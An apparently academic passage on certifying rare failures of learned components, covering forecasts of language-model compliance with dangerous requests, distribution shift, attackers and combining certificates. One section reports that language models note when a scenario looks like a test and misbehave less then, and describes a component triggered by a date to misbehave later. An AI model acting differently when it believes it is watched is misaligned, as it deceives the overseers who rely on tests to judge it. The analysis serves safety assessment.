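Companies that run language models face the same problem of scale, because they test a model on thousands of requests and then receive billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the worst of those later requests from the test requests. For each test request, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with a particular unwanted behaviour. This is informative even if the behaviour never occurs in the test, because it distinguishes a request with a one in 1,000 chance of producing the behaviour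 from one with a one in a billion chance.

They convert each probability $q$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln q),$$

which rises with $q$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, says that the tails of many distributions come to resemble one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. If they are right, the score $\psi_n$ that one request in $n$ exceeds follows a straight line,

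$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b.$$

They estimate $a$ and $b$ from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger $n$.

Suppose the model complies with the worst of 1,000 test requests with a probability $q$ of one in 10,000, so that $-\ln q$ is 9.2, and the fitted line rises by 0.3 for every tenfold increase in requests. Each such increase then multiplies $-\ln q$ by $e^{-0.3}$, or 0.74. The forecast probability that the model complies with the worst request is 0.0011 for 10,000 requests, 0.0064 for 100,000, and 0.024, or about once in 42 attempts, for a million.

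Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for models of the Claude family, mostly on requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value. Across all their settings for this kind of misuse, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. This suggests that the highest scores are a better guide to the tail than the bulk of the data.

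A forecast that is too low 34% of the time cannot serve as an upper bound at 99% confidence. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, because checking larger forecasts would have taken too much computation. They think the method could extrapolate to billions of requests, but this is untested. They also drew the test requests and the later requests from the same distribution, whereas real attackers adapt their requests.

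### When the line fails

Schwarzer and Niekum found much larger errors on requests from real users. They used 85,601 prompts labeled toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. They tested eleven models, from 270 million to 32 billion weights, and made each forecast from 44 prompts. For every model, the median forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst deployment size for each model, the true value was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to predict.

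They trace the error to three sources. First, the ten highest scores vary by chance even when the tail is perfectly straight, and the usual way of plotting them makes the forecast slightly too high on average. Second, the tail may curve away from the line in either direction. Third, the test may lack a rare kind of request that appears later. In one of their experiments, such requests made up 0.32% of the total. At that rate, a test of 44 requests has an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, the line describes only the ordinary requests, and no method that uses only these can predict the others.

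The forecasts can also be too high. With 5,000 prompts and a deployment ten times as large, they were too high on average for four of five scores that Schwarzer and Niekum computed from real conversations. For one of the four, which again measured the chance of an offensive first word, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000. An assessor therefore cannot correct the forecasts by adding a fixed margin, because the size and direction of the error are unpredictable.

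### Training a model to have a predictable tail

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks into a small test set and a large deployment set. They use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set, then adjust the model's weights to reduce the forecast's squared error.

A model could also become predictable by failing more often. When the researchers trained one without a safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of the unwanted behaviour rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. They therefore block any training signal that would raise a task's risk score. A milder version lets scores rise, but no higher than before training, and is meant to change the model as little as possible.

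In the main experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. Training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for ordinary safety training. It also lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. In a simulated maze with rare traps, it reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, slightly less than the factor of 15 from ordinary training for good performance.

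The results on real toxic prompts were more modest. In the first attempts the forecasts improved, but the models answered most ordinary questions with rows of asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum rightly do not count these runs as successes. The milder version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and so the typical error by a factor of 1.8. Forecasts improved for 33 of 40 sets of prompts not used in training, and the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary questions normally.

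A model might also learn to lower its score without becoming safer. The score in the password experiment covered only the first token (a word or piece of a word) of the reply, so the model could have leaked the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this with 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. The untrained version leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained version in none.

The method needs the model's weights and many tasks whose risk at deployment scale is already known. A developer could use it before handing a component over, but an outside assessor with black-box access could not. The largest model trained had 8 billion weights. The tests covered only new tasks of the same kinds as those in training, so a predictable tail there does not guarantee one for a kind of request nobody had collected.

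### Failure rates within reach

How small a failure rate testing alone can establish depends mainly on how quickly runs can be completed. The table shows how long it takes to collect the failure-free runs needed for 99% confidence on a test track that stages 100 encounters per day, and in simulators that run one encounter per second.

| Failure probability per run | Clean runs | Test track | One simulator | 1,000 simulators |
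|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4,603 | 46 days | 77 minutes | 5 seconds |
| 10⁻⁴ | 46,050 | 15 months | 13 hours | 46 seconds |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 million | 126 years | 53 days | 77 minutes |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 billion | 126,000 years | 146 years | 53 days |

Physical tests can support a failure probability between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 per encounter. Fleets can collect more data because their owners are paid to drive them. With hundreds of millions of miles, they can test fatality rates near the human rate of about 10⁻⁸ per mile, but only after the cars are on public roads. Simulation can test failure rates as low as 10⁻⁹ per encounter within weeks. For that result to hold, the simulator and the test oracle must err less than once in a billion encounters, and no experiment has established that for any driving simulator.

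The other methods either save fewer runs than these gaps require or provide no check on the result. The strong prior used by Zhao and colleagues cut the necessary mileage by a factor of four, but only for an assessor who was already 90% sure of a much stronger claim. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to cut the number of runs by a factor of 10 to 20 where they could produce the failures they were looking for. Extreme-value forecasts have reached up to 1,000 times beyond the test, but their errors often exceeded a factor of 10. A fitted bell curve can give any number, including 10⁻⁹, because nothing in the sample contradicts it.

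Littlewood and Strigini deny that their original paper set a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand, though it is often cited for one. They call the idea that all systems share the same limit "absurd". A regulator can therefore ask each applicant how much of the support for a claimed failure rate comes from failure-free runs and how much comes from a prior, a simulator or a fitted curve. For a learned braking component with a claimed rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, nearly all of the support would come from the last three.

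## Whether the tested conditions are the conditions of use

Even billions of failure-free runs support a claim about failure probability only for the distribution they were drawn from. A tail-risk bound holds only for one distribution of encounters, and a worst-case guarantee only for one set of them. Supporters of both therefore have to ask how far the conditions of use differ from the certified ones, although some differences undermine only one kind of certificate.

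### The cost of a mismatch

Let $P$ be the operational profile and $Q$ the distribution of encounters in the test. Their total variation distance is

$$\eta = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|,$$

the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any set $A$ of encounters. One such set contains exactly the encounters in which the component fails. If the test established that $Q(L > 0) \le p$, then

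$$P(L > 0) \le Q(L > 0) + \eta \le p + \eta.$$

No tighter limit is possible without further information. Suppose that, in use, encounters of a kind absent from the test replace safe encounters that had total probability $\eta$ in the test, and that the component fails in all the new ones. The failure probability then rises by exactly $\eta$.

If a fraction $\eta$ = 0.001 of encounters could be of a new kind, a certificate that bounds the failure probability at $p$ = 10⁻⁶ under test conditions supports a bound of only 0.001001 in use. Testing a thousand times longer, to certify $p$ = 10⁻⁹, would lower that bound to 0.001000001. Once $\eta$ is much larger than $p$, more runs from the same distribution barely improve the bound.

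Mismatch between simulation and use affects certificates with modest targets much less. Vincent and colleagues show that if the mismatch they measure between the two loss distributions is at most $\eta$, a bound on the VaR at level $\alpha + \eta$ in the simulator is a valid bound on the VaR at level $\alpha$ in use. With $\eta = 0.001$, an assessor who wants to bound the 99% VaR in use has to bound the 99.1% VaR in the simulator, which takes 510 runs instead of 459. With $\eta = 0.01$, the required level reaches 100%, and no number of runs is enough.

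For CVaR, the assessor has to assume that the loss in the unfamiliar encounters reaches its ceiling. Component A has a 99% CVaR of −1.7. If the loss in one encounter in 1,000 rises from −2 to a ceiling of 30 metres, the CVaR becomes (30 + 1 + 8 × (−2)) / 10 = 1.5, and A no longer meets a limit of zero.

A proof over a set $X$ has a similar weakness. It gives

$$P(L > 0) \le P(x \notin X),$$

so if one encounter in 1,000 falls outside $X$, the proof also supports a failure probability of only 0.001. But changes of frequency within $X$ weaken only a tail-risk bound, not the proof.

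### Simulators

Vincent and colleagues assume that the simulator reproduces the real system exactly, which they admit is never quite true. They tested bounds that tolerate some rise in failure probability by giving a simulated robot a starting position that varied more or less than the bound allowed for. The bounds kept their stated confidence whenever the rise stayed within the tolerance. The tolerances ran up to 15 percentage points, which is reasonable for a laboratory robot but far too large for certifying a failure probability of one in a million.

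Engineers can measure a simulator's error by running the same encounter in the simulator and in reality. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses a few such pairs to correct the average from many simulated runs. If a robot succeeds in 80% of simulated runs, and the pairs show that reality is 10 points worse on average, the corrected estimate is 70%, with a margin for the small number of pairs. The method needed 20 to 25% fewer hardware trials to reach a similar bound on average performance. But fifty pairs will probably contain no failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs, so they cannot show whether the simulator reproduces such failures.

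### Season and place

A new season or a new town can change how often each kind of encounter occurs. Suppose the braking component fails in 0.01% of encounters on dry roads and 1% on wet ones. If 5% of test encounters were wet, the failure probability in the test was about 0.06%. In a rainy autumn with 30% wet encounters, it is about 0.3%, five times as high. The total variation distance between the two mixes of encounters is 0.25, so the general limit would allow a failure probability of more than 25%. An assessor who knows that only the share of wet roads has changed can reweight the test results and get 0.3% instead.

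Reweighting fails if the same inputs now lead to different outcomes. For example, two roads may look identical to the camera even though one is more slippery. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that data without recorded outcomes cannot reveal this kind of change, so its guarantee assumes no such change occurs.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) measures both kinds of change for classifiers that may decline to answer. When requests outside the system's task rose to 30% of the total, precision, the share of accepted answers that were right, fell to 75.3% under the old policy. Exact reweighting raised precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. Changed outcomes were more damaging. At a severity of 5%, recalibrating with fresh labels restored precision to 91.3% but roughly halved the number of answers, and at 10% the recalibrated system declined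 every request. Monitoring was slow to detect changes in outcomes, and 2,000 checks detected only 11.3% of those with a severity of 2.5%.

### Feedback from the component's own actions

A component can also change its own operating conditions. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) describes a case from power grids, where operators have to know whether losing any single line would overload the others. A learned model can predict which losses are dangerous much faster than a full calculation, and engineers can use past data to set the score below which they trust it. But the controller that relies on these predictions also decides how power flows, so it moves the grid into states that are rare in the past data. Reweighting the past data would require the ratio between the new and old frequencies of these states,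 which is unknown. The proposed remedy is to audit a fresh random sample from current operation with the full calculation, and to use the learned model only to choose what else to check.

For a car or a robot, the assessor can run the whole system with the component in control. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) draws starting states from the deployment distribution and counts the runs that ever enter an unsafe state. The test therefore includes the component's influence on later moments of a run. When no run fails, the calculation agrees with the zero-failure rule.

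This doesn't cover feedback between runs. Once pedestrians notice that a new kind of car always stops, some may step out later and closer, which would change the starting states. No test before deployment can sample that behaviour, because the cars on the road cause it.

### Attackers

An attacker chooses the encounter instead of drawing it from a distribution. Let $R$ be the set of encounters that the attacker can bring about. If the attacker may use any distribution $A$ over $R$, the highest failure probability they can cause is

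$$\sup_{A} A(L > 0) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } L(x) > 0 \text{ for some } x \in R, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The only useful certificate against such an attacker is a proof that $R$ contains no failure, which is a worst-case guarantee.

Real attackers have limited resources, so a low failure probability still slows them down. If the failure probability is 10⁻⁶, an attacker who tries random encounters has an even chance of finding a failure within about 693,000 attempts. This takes eight days on a copy of the component in a simulator that runs one encounter per second, and a guided search may be much faster. The attacker can then try to stage the same encounter in front of every car that runs the network.

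Some certificates deliberately exclude malicious attacks. Levy and Perl explain that their statistical method does so because it follows aviation practice, which models failures as random events. This is defensible, since brakes are not certified against sabotage either. But a saboteur has to reach each car separately, whereas one printed pattern may cause failures across a whole fleet. If attackers cause a share $\lambda$ of all encounters, the failure probability can rise from $p$ to about $p + \lambda$, so the regulator needs a limit on $\lambda$, which it cannot get from past accident data.

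The boundary between attack and ordinary use is also unclear for language models. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time after minor changes in syntax, which ordinary users make without meaning to deceive.

Proofs are also hard to apply to attackers, because someone must describe $R$. A verifier can cover every small change to every pixel, but an attacker can make larger changes with a poster or a lamp.

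### Components that recognise a test

A component may also behave differently because it detects that someone is testing it. The best-known case involved ordinary software. In 2015, the United States Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen diesel cars contained a program that detected emissions tests and turned the emission controls fully on only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

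Learned components can acquire such behaviour without anyone programming it. Since 2025, developers and outside evaluators of large language models have reported that some models write, in their reasoning before an answer, that a scenario looks like a test. In several evaluations, models misbehaved less often when they had written this, though a model may also recognise a test without writing so. In some experiments, misbehaviour became more common when researchers weakened the internal activity associated with recognising a test. A low rate of misbehaviour in an artificial scenario is therefore weak evidence about real use, although these findings do not establish that the models intend to deceive anyone.

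The total variation distance measures how serious the problem can become. If someone mixes equal numbers of encounters from the test and from use, the best possible detector sorts them correctly with probability

$$\frac{1 + \eta}{2}.$$

At $\eta = 0.001$, even the best possible detector can tell test encounters from those in use only 50.05% of the time, so a component that behaves differently in use can have a failure probability at most 0.001 higher there than in testing. If the assessor's own classifier can tell them apart with 75% accuracy, $\eta$ is at least 0.5. Poor accuracy doesn't show that $\eta$ is small, because the component may detect a difference that the classifier missed.

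A component's input includes everything it receives during a test, including the date and location. A component programmed to misbehave from next January can use the date to distinguish every test held this year from later use. Testers can make tests harder to detect by replaying inputs recorded during real use, or by checking a random sample of real operation afterwards. A proof from the weights avoids the problem because it covers all inputs in the specified set and involves no test for the component to detect.

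### Worst-case CVaR

An assessor who cannot remove the mismatch can bound the tail for a whole ambiguity set, as Kishida does for all input distributions with a given mean and covariance. For a single loss with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a short calculation shows where the limit on CVaR comes from. Suppose that the worst $1-\alpha$ share of runs has an average loss of $\mu + a$ and the rest an average of $\mu - b$. The two parts must balance, so $(1-\alpha)a = \alpha b$. Any variation within the parts only adds to the variance, so

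$$\sigma^2 \ge (1-\alpha)a^2 + \alpha b^2 = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,a^2,$$

which means that the CVaR, $\mu + a$, is at most $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$. At 99%, this is the mean plus 9.95 standard deviations. A loss that is 9.95 standard deviations above the mean in 1% of runs, and about a tenth of one below it in the others, reaches this bound exactly. For a normal distribution, the 99% CVaR is the mean plus only 2.67 standard deviations. If the car's stopping distance has a standard deviation of half a metre, an assessor who trusts the bell curve will ask for an average of 1.3 metres to spare beyond the required gap. An assessor who trusts only the mean and standard deviation will ask for 5 metres.

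This protects against an unknown shape, but not against a change in the mean or standard deviation, which a new season usually brings. It also depends on how well the assessor knows these two numbers. If a short test of component B shows only losses of −2, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the formula gives a CVaR of −2, although the true value is 0.2.

The simple formula needs only measured losses, so it works for a black box. Kishida's full method starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates what the network does with them, which requires every weight and bias, the arrangement of the layers and the type of activation function. The calculation uses a matrix with one row for each input and hidden neuron, plus one more. Kishida's largest example classifies 8 × 8-pixel digits using 64 inputs and 32 hidden neurons, so its matrix has 97 rows. A network with a million neurons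 would need a matrix with about a trillion entries.

Kishida tested that classifier, which is right on 98% of test images, with inputs from six distributions that shared the mean and covariance of images of the digit 6. The margin was the score for 6 minus the highest other score. In the worst 20% of cases, the margin averaged 6.45 for uniform inputs, 4.28 for normal ones and −0.09 for Student's t-distribution, which has heavy tails. The method was meant to cover all six distributions, but its certified condition is a quadratic expression built from the scores, and satisfying it evidently did not keep the average margin in the tail positive. A certifier would need the guarantee to apply to the quantity that matters for safety.

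Other ambiguity sets contain every distribution within some distance of the tested one. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) measures that distance with an f-divergence, one of a family of measures that includes total variation, and allows any distribution within a stated limit. It uses the fact that processing data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart, so a limit on the change in the distribution of the system's paths also limits the change in the distribution of the losses computed from them.

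The Wasserstein distance also depends on how far encounters move. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) uses it to bound the loss of accuracy in classifiers that add random noise to their inputs. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* combines it with a verifier. If the verifier proves that the loss changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, a shift of $\rho$ raises the average loss by at most $K\rho$. The 99% CVaR can rise by up to 100 times as much, because the whole shift may fall on the worst 1% of runs. With $K = 20$ metres and $\rho = 0.001$, the mean rises by at most 2 centimetres and the CVaR by at most 2 metres. The worst-case proof about the component makes the statistical bound robust to the shift, provided the proof also holds for the new encounters.

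### How much risk can grow between two systems

Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, compare the paths of two systems instead of their distributions. The nominal system is the model in which engineers test the controller, and the perturbed system is the one in which it has to work. Suppose that, under the same random events, the two paths never lie more than $\Delta$ apart. The loss measures how close a path comes to breaking the requirement, so moving the path by $\Delta$ raises the loss by at most $\Delta$. If $L$ is the nominal loss and $\bar L$ the perturbed one, then $\bar L \le L + \Delta$ in every run. Any risk measure $\rho$ that satisfies monotonicity and translation invariance, including VaR and CVaR, then gives

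$$\rho(\bar L) \le \rho(L) + \Delta.$$

The difficulty is finding $\Delta$. One method multiplies limits on how strongly each part of the system responds to a change, but the product can grow at every time step. If an error grows by 10% per step, it is 117 times as large after 50 steps. Controllers that actively cancel disturbances avoid this growth, but this has to be proved.

Cleaveland and colleagues also let the distance between the paths be a random number $\Gamma$. For a measure that is monotone and subadditive,

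$$\rho(\bar L) \le \rho(L) + \rho(\Gamma).$$

The theorem requires a subadditive risk measure. CVaR is subadditive but VaR is not, so the theorem does not justify the VaR figures derived from it. An assessor could repair those figures by bounding each term at the 95% level instead of 90%.

Their first case study is an F1/10 car, a model racing car a tenth of full size, which has to turn a corner in a hallway without hitting the walls. The car measures distances with 21 laser beams. They trained six neural network controllers in a simulator with nearly ideal sensor readings, then tested them with five beams missing and with a learned sensor model that imitates readings from a real hallway. Each figure for the three sensor models comes from 50,000 runs and is an upper bound, with 95% confidence, on the 90% CVaR. The last column shows the theorem's limit for the learned model, calculated from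 the results with missing beams.

| Controller | Ideal sensor | Missing beams | Learned sensor model | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.080 | 0.152 | 0.167 | 2.35 |
| 2 | −0.044 | 0.126 | 0.121 | 2.53 |
| 3 | −0.030 | 0.201 | 0.184 | 2.06 |
| 4 | −0.079 | 0.106 | 0.152 | 2.23 |
| 5 | −0.056 | 0.095 | 0.106 | 1.75 |
| 6 | −0.044 | 0.078 | 0.103 | 1.63 |

All six controllers pass with the ideal sensor and fail with both others. Controller 1 has the lowest risk with the ideal sensor but the second-highest with the learned model, while controller 6 moves from fifth-lowest to lowest. Results in the simulator therefore did not predict which controller would perform best. The theorem's upper bounds on risk all hold, but they are 11 to 21 times as high as the measured risks, a much larger gap than Cleaveland and colleagues' description of "a bit larger" suggests.

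The second study concerns an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline on the seabed and must return to a set range of distances from the pipeline whenever it leaves that range. The nominal system is a simplified, mostly linear model, and the perturbed system is a detailed physics simulator. Each of the four controllers is named after the safety range used in its training. The figures are again 90% CVaRs, from 5,000 runs of the simplified model and 300 runs of the simulator.

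| Controller | Simple model | Detailed simulator | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −7.0 | −4.4 | 13.0 |
| 15 | 2.3 | 13.1 | 43.1 |
| 30 | −5.3 | 8.8 | 21.5 |
| 50 | −7.4 | −5.5 | 16.2 |

Here the simple model correctly identified the two best controllers. But controller 30 passed in the simple model and failed in the detailed one. Part of the increase may come from the smaller sample. The theorem would not have certified any of the four, even the two that performed safely.

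The random version of the bound also has a practical flaw, which Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge. Estimating $\Gamma$ requires runs of the perturbed system, and an assessor who has those runs can measure that system's risk directly. The runs must also use the same random events in both systems, which is possible with two simulators but often not with a simulator and a real road. Neither study measured the risk of a real vehicle.

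### What the records leave out

Data from actual use would settle many of these questions, provided the records contain enough detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a safety monitor that checks a car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger, but many logs record only that a failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad ask how much the missing detail matters to an assessor using conservative Bayesian inference, the method Zhao and colleagues applied to road tests.

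In one example, the assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the failure probability is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision, and needs 95% confidence in some weaker limit. As long as the monitor never fails, it makes no difference whether the log records the type of failure. If the monitor then fails once, after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, the assessor regains 95% confidence after roughly 10¹⁰ further correct decisions when the log doesn't record the type, and after about 10¹³ when it does.

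With a weaker prior, the assessor who knows the type of failure never regains confidence. This prior sets a minimum for the total failure probability but not for each type, so it allows that a good monitor may never miss a danger and may fail only by intervening needlessly. Under that assumption, a single missed danger proves that the monitor is bad. An assessor who sees only "one failure" cannot conclude this, and ends up more confident because they know less. Salako and Muhammad's remedy is to repeat the calculation for every possible combination of failure types and keep the lowest confidence.

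If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the log does not show whether braking was necessary, so someone has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, usually with another simulator. A long failure-free record may also come from easy conditions. In Salako and Muhammad's analysis, if an assessor has some doubt that successive decisions are independent, their confidence first rises as the record grows but eventually falls towards zero, because a long spell of easy conditions becomes a plausible explanation. Their results apply only to periods without major changes in the software or its surroundings.

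### Who can justify the size of the ambiguity set

Every repair that uses an ambiguity set must specify the set's size. Vincent and colleagues concede that choosing it "may be challenging". In *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, the size is either prescribed or set to an upper confidence bound calculated from data.

Calculating it from data can cost more than a new test. To show that the loss distributions in test and use differ by at most 0.001 everywhere, with 99% confidence and the DKW inequality, an assessor needs at least

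$$\frac{\ln 100}{2 \times 0.001^2} \approx 2.3 \text{ million}$$

runs from actual use. But 4,603 failure-free runs from actual use would support a failure probability of 0.001 directly, without the old test. An ambiguity set saves effort only when its size comes from some other kind of knowledge.

Who has that knowledge depends on the source of the mismatch. The simulator's developers can compare its output with track tests and use physics to work out how far tyre grip or sensor noise can vary. The operator has weather records and traffic counts, which can help bound how common wet roads or school crossings will become. The only direct evidence about feedback comes from releasing the component in stages and sampling again at each stage. Frequency data cannot bound what an attacker will try, so security specialists have to state what an attacker could physically do, which gives a verifier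 a set of possible attacks to cover.

The supplier benefits from a small ambiguity set, so someone else should approve its size. A regulator could set a minimum $\eta$ for each type of evidence, for instance 0.01 for an unvalidated simulator and 0.001 for one that engineers have compared with thousands of real runs. These values would be partly a policy choice, like the risk level. They would also prevent a supplier from claiming 10⁻⁶ from simulated runs alone, because that claim requires evidence that $\eta$ is at most 10⁻⁶.

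## From a component's certificate to a safe system

A certificate for the braking network covers one part of the car. The camera, the brakes and the software that links them need their own certificates, and the regulator has to judge what all the certificates establish together.

### How certificates combine

Engineers combine worst-case guarantees by logic, a method called assume-guarantee reasoning. Each proof shows that if a part's inputs meet one condition, its outputs meet another. Suppose the camera's maker proves that the camera delivers a clear image of any pedestrian within 40 metres in daylight. The network's developer proves that a clear image of a pedestrian in the car's path leads to a full braking command within 0.2 seconds, and the brakes' maker proves that this command slows the car by at least 8 metres per second squared on a dry road. Together, the proofs guarantee this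 braking for every pedestrian in the car's path within 40 metres, in daylight on a dry road. Linking more proofs in this way does not make the conclusion less certain. But if the network's proof assumes a clean lens and nobody has proved that the lens stays clean, the guarantee does not cover encounters with a dirty lens.

Proofs about two parts of a system can be circular. If part A behaves well whenever part B does, and B behaves well whenever A does, both statements are true even when neither part behaves well. Engineers avoid this by proving that both parts behave well at the start and that each part's behaviour depends only on what the other did earlier.

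Probability bounds add up. If $E_i$ is the event that part $i$ fails and $p_i$ its probability, then for $K$ parts

$$P(E_1 \cup \dots \cup E_K) \le p_1 + \dots + p_K,$$

whether or not the failures are independent. Ten parts with failure probabilities of at most 10⁻⁴ give at most 10⁻³. The chances of a false bound add up too, so ten certificates at 99% confidence are all true with a probability of at least 90%. Limits on CVaR also add up if the system's loss is at most the sum of the parts' losses, because CVaR is subadditive, but limits on VaR may not.

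Testing the assembled car usually takes fewer runs than testing its parts separately. To support a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence, an assessor needs 46,050 clean runs of the whole car. If the assessor tests ten parts separately, each has to meet 10⁻⁵ at 99.9% confidence, which takes about 690,000 clean runs per part. Separate tests are worthwhile mainly when a part runs much faster on its own or when many products share it.

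The sum bounds only the chance that some part fails. A separate proof, like the one about the pedestrian in daylight, must show that the car is safe whenever no part fails. Each failure probability must also hold for the inputs that the part actually receives from its neighbours. A planning program tested on perfect lists of nearby objects may fail more often when the list comes from a camera network.

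### Common causes and exposure

When failures share a common cause, the sum of the parts' failure rates is too cautious for a system that needs every part to work, but backups become dangerous to rely on because they can fail together. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) gives an example of two parts that each fail in 5% of cases. If the failures are independent, a system that needs both parts fails in 9.75% of cases, and one that uses the second part as a backup fails in 0.25%. With a correlation of 0.3, the first rate falls to 8.3%, but the second rises to 1.67%, nearly seven times as high.

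IEC 61508 includes a method for estimating this effect that assumes a share β of one part's failures also disables its backup. If two sensors each fail in one run in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both would fail in one run per million. If β is 5%, shared causes alone disable both in 50 runs per million. The standard's guidance on choosing β concerns hardware, so it is little help for two networks trained on similar data.

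Repeated use increases the risk as well. A system that fails with probability $p$ per mission fails at least once in $n$ independent missions with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If failures are independent, a risk of 0.001 per mission gives a 63% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 missions. Keeping that chance below 1% requires a risk of about 10⁻⁵ per mission. If failures cluster, as they may in a fleet whose members all run the same network, the chance of at least one failure is lower, but several may happen at once. The certificate's confidence doesn't shrink with the number of missions, because the same bound applies to every mission as long as the component and the operational profile stay the same.

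### TaxiNet

TaxiNet is a neural network that uses a camera image to estimate an aircraft's distance from the runway centre line and its angle to that line. A controller uses these two estimates to steer the aircraft, which must stay within 8 metres of the line and 35 degrees of its direction. Verifying the camera, network and aircraft together is infeasible, so *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Pasareanu) replaces the camera and network with a simplified description, called an abstraction, and analyses the rest of the system with standard tools.

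The first version of the abstraction is probabilistic. The controller distinguishes three ranges of distance and three of angle, which gives nine states within the limits. From 11,108 labelled images, the researchers counted how often the network reports each state for each true state of the aircraft. These frequencies, the controller and a model of the aircraft's motion form a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one. The program PRISM calculates the probability that the aircraft breaks a limit, and another program, FACT, derives a confidence interval for it. The abstraction grows with the number of states, not with the size of the network, so the method would also work for a much larger network.

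This calculation assumes that errors on different images are independent, which may be far too optimistic. Suppose the network misreads 10% of images and the aircraft leaves the runway after three misreadings in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability that the network misreads any given three successive images is 0.001, but if the errors come from a low sun that lasts for minutes, it may be close to 0.1. The frequencies also apply only to conditions like those in the 11,108 images. Pasareanu replies that a system should be safe at least in this average case. That is a reasonable minimum requirement, but it does not make the figure a bound for other conditions.

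The second version is a worst-case abstraction. The researchers first assume perfect perception and repair any faults in the controller. They then let the network output anything and compute the weakest assumption, which is the most permissive condition on those outputs that keeps the aircraft within its limits. For example, when the aircraft is more than 2.7 metres to one side and turned by more than 11.66 degrees, the network may report the correct state or either of two neighbouring ones, but any of the other six would eventually lead to a violation. This specification is more useful than "always be right" because it allows errors that the controller can tolerate, and developers can use it in training and testing.

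Nobody has proved that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption. Pasareanu doubts that anyone could, given the size of such networks and the variety of their surroundings, and proposes checking the assumption during operation instead. A monitor checks the network's outputs and stops the aircraft if they violate the assumption. The worst-case guarantee then applies to the system with its monitor, but some stops may be unnecessary.

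### Errors that the system can absorb

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) tested two networks on the same task in a flight simulator. One network had a small bias on one side of the centre line, and the other made substantial errors on the opposite side. Both still kept the aircraft on course well enough because the controller was robust. When the lens was dirty, the network with the better overall performance failed if the dirt was in certain places, while the other was less sensitive to it. The networks' error rates alone would not have shown that the controller could tolerate their errors, or that dirt would affect them differently.

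In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues conclude that engineers should stop demanding perfect components and instead limit how far the components' combined errors can push the system off its intended path. Their main example is a control program that sometimes finishes too late, which may be harmless on a straight road but dangerous in a sharp manoeuvre. One of their requirements allows at most $m$ missed deadlines in a row. This is weaker than forbidding all misses but, unlike a limit on the probability of failure, it rules out long runs of them.

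The same form would suit the braking network. At ten images per second, missing a pedestrian in two successive images delays braking by about 0.2 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres in that time. If the car has that much room to spare, the network may miss the pedestrian in two images in a row but not more. A low error rate per image does not guarantee this limit, since the errors may all occur during one encounter with a pedestrian.

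### An average guarantee and a guarantee for one chain

Li studied a security agent made of two steps, each performed by a language model. The first sorts network traffic into five categories, such as normal traffic or a denial-of-service attack, and the second identifies which of four variants an attack is. Each step returns a set of labels that should contain the true one, and the chain fails if either set doesn't. Conformal prediction sets a threshold for each step so that it misses the true label at most 5% of the time. The chain therefore fails at most 10% of the time, the sum of the two limits.

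Like other conformal guarantees, this 10% is an average, here over all the calibrations the developer might have carried out, so the one chain a customer uses may fail more often. Across six language models and two datasets, Li's chains succeeded in 92.7% of cases on average. One of the 12 combinations fell slightly short of the target, at 89.4%, which is consistent with the guarantee because it doesn't cover individual chains.

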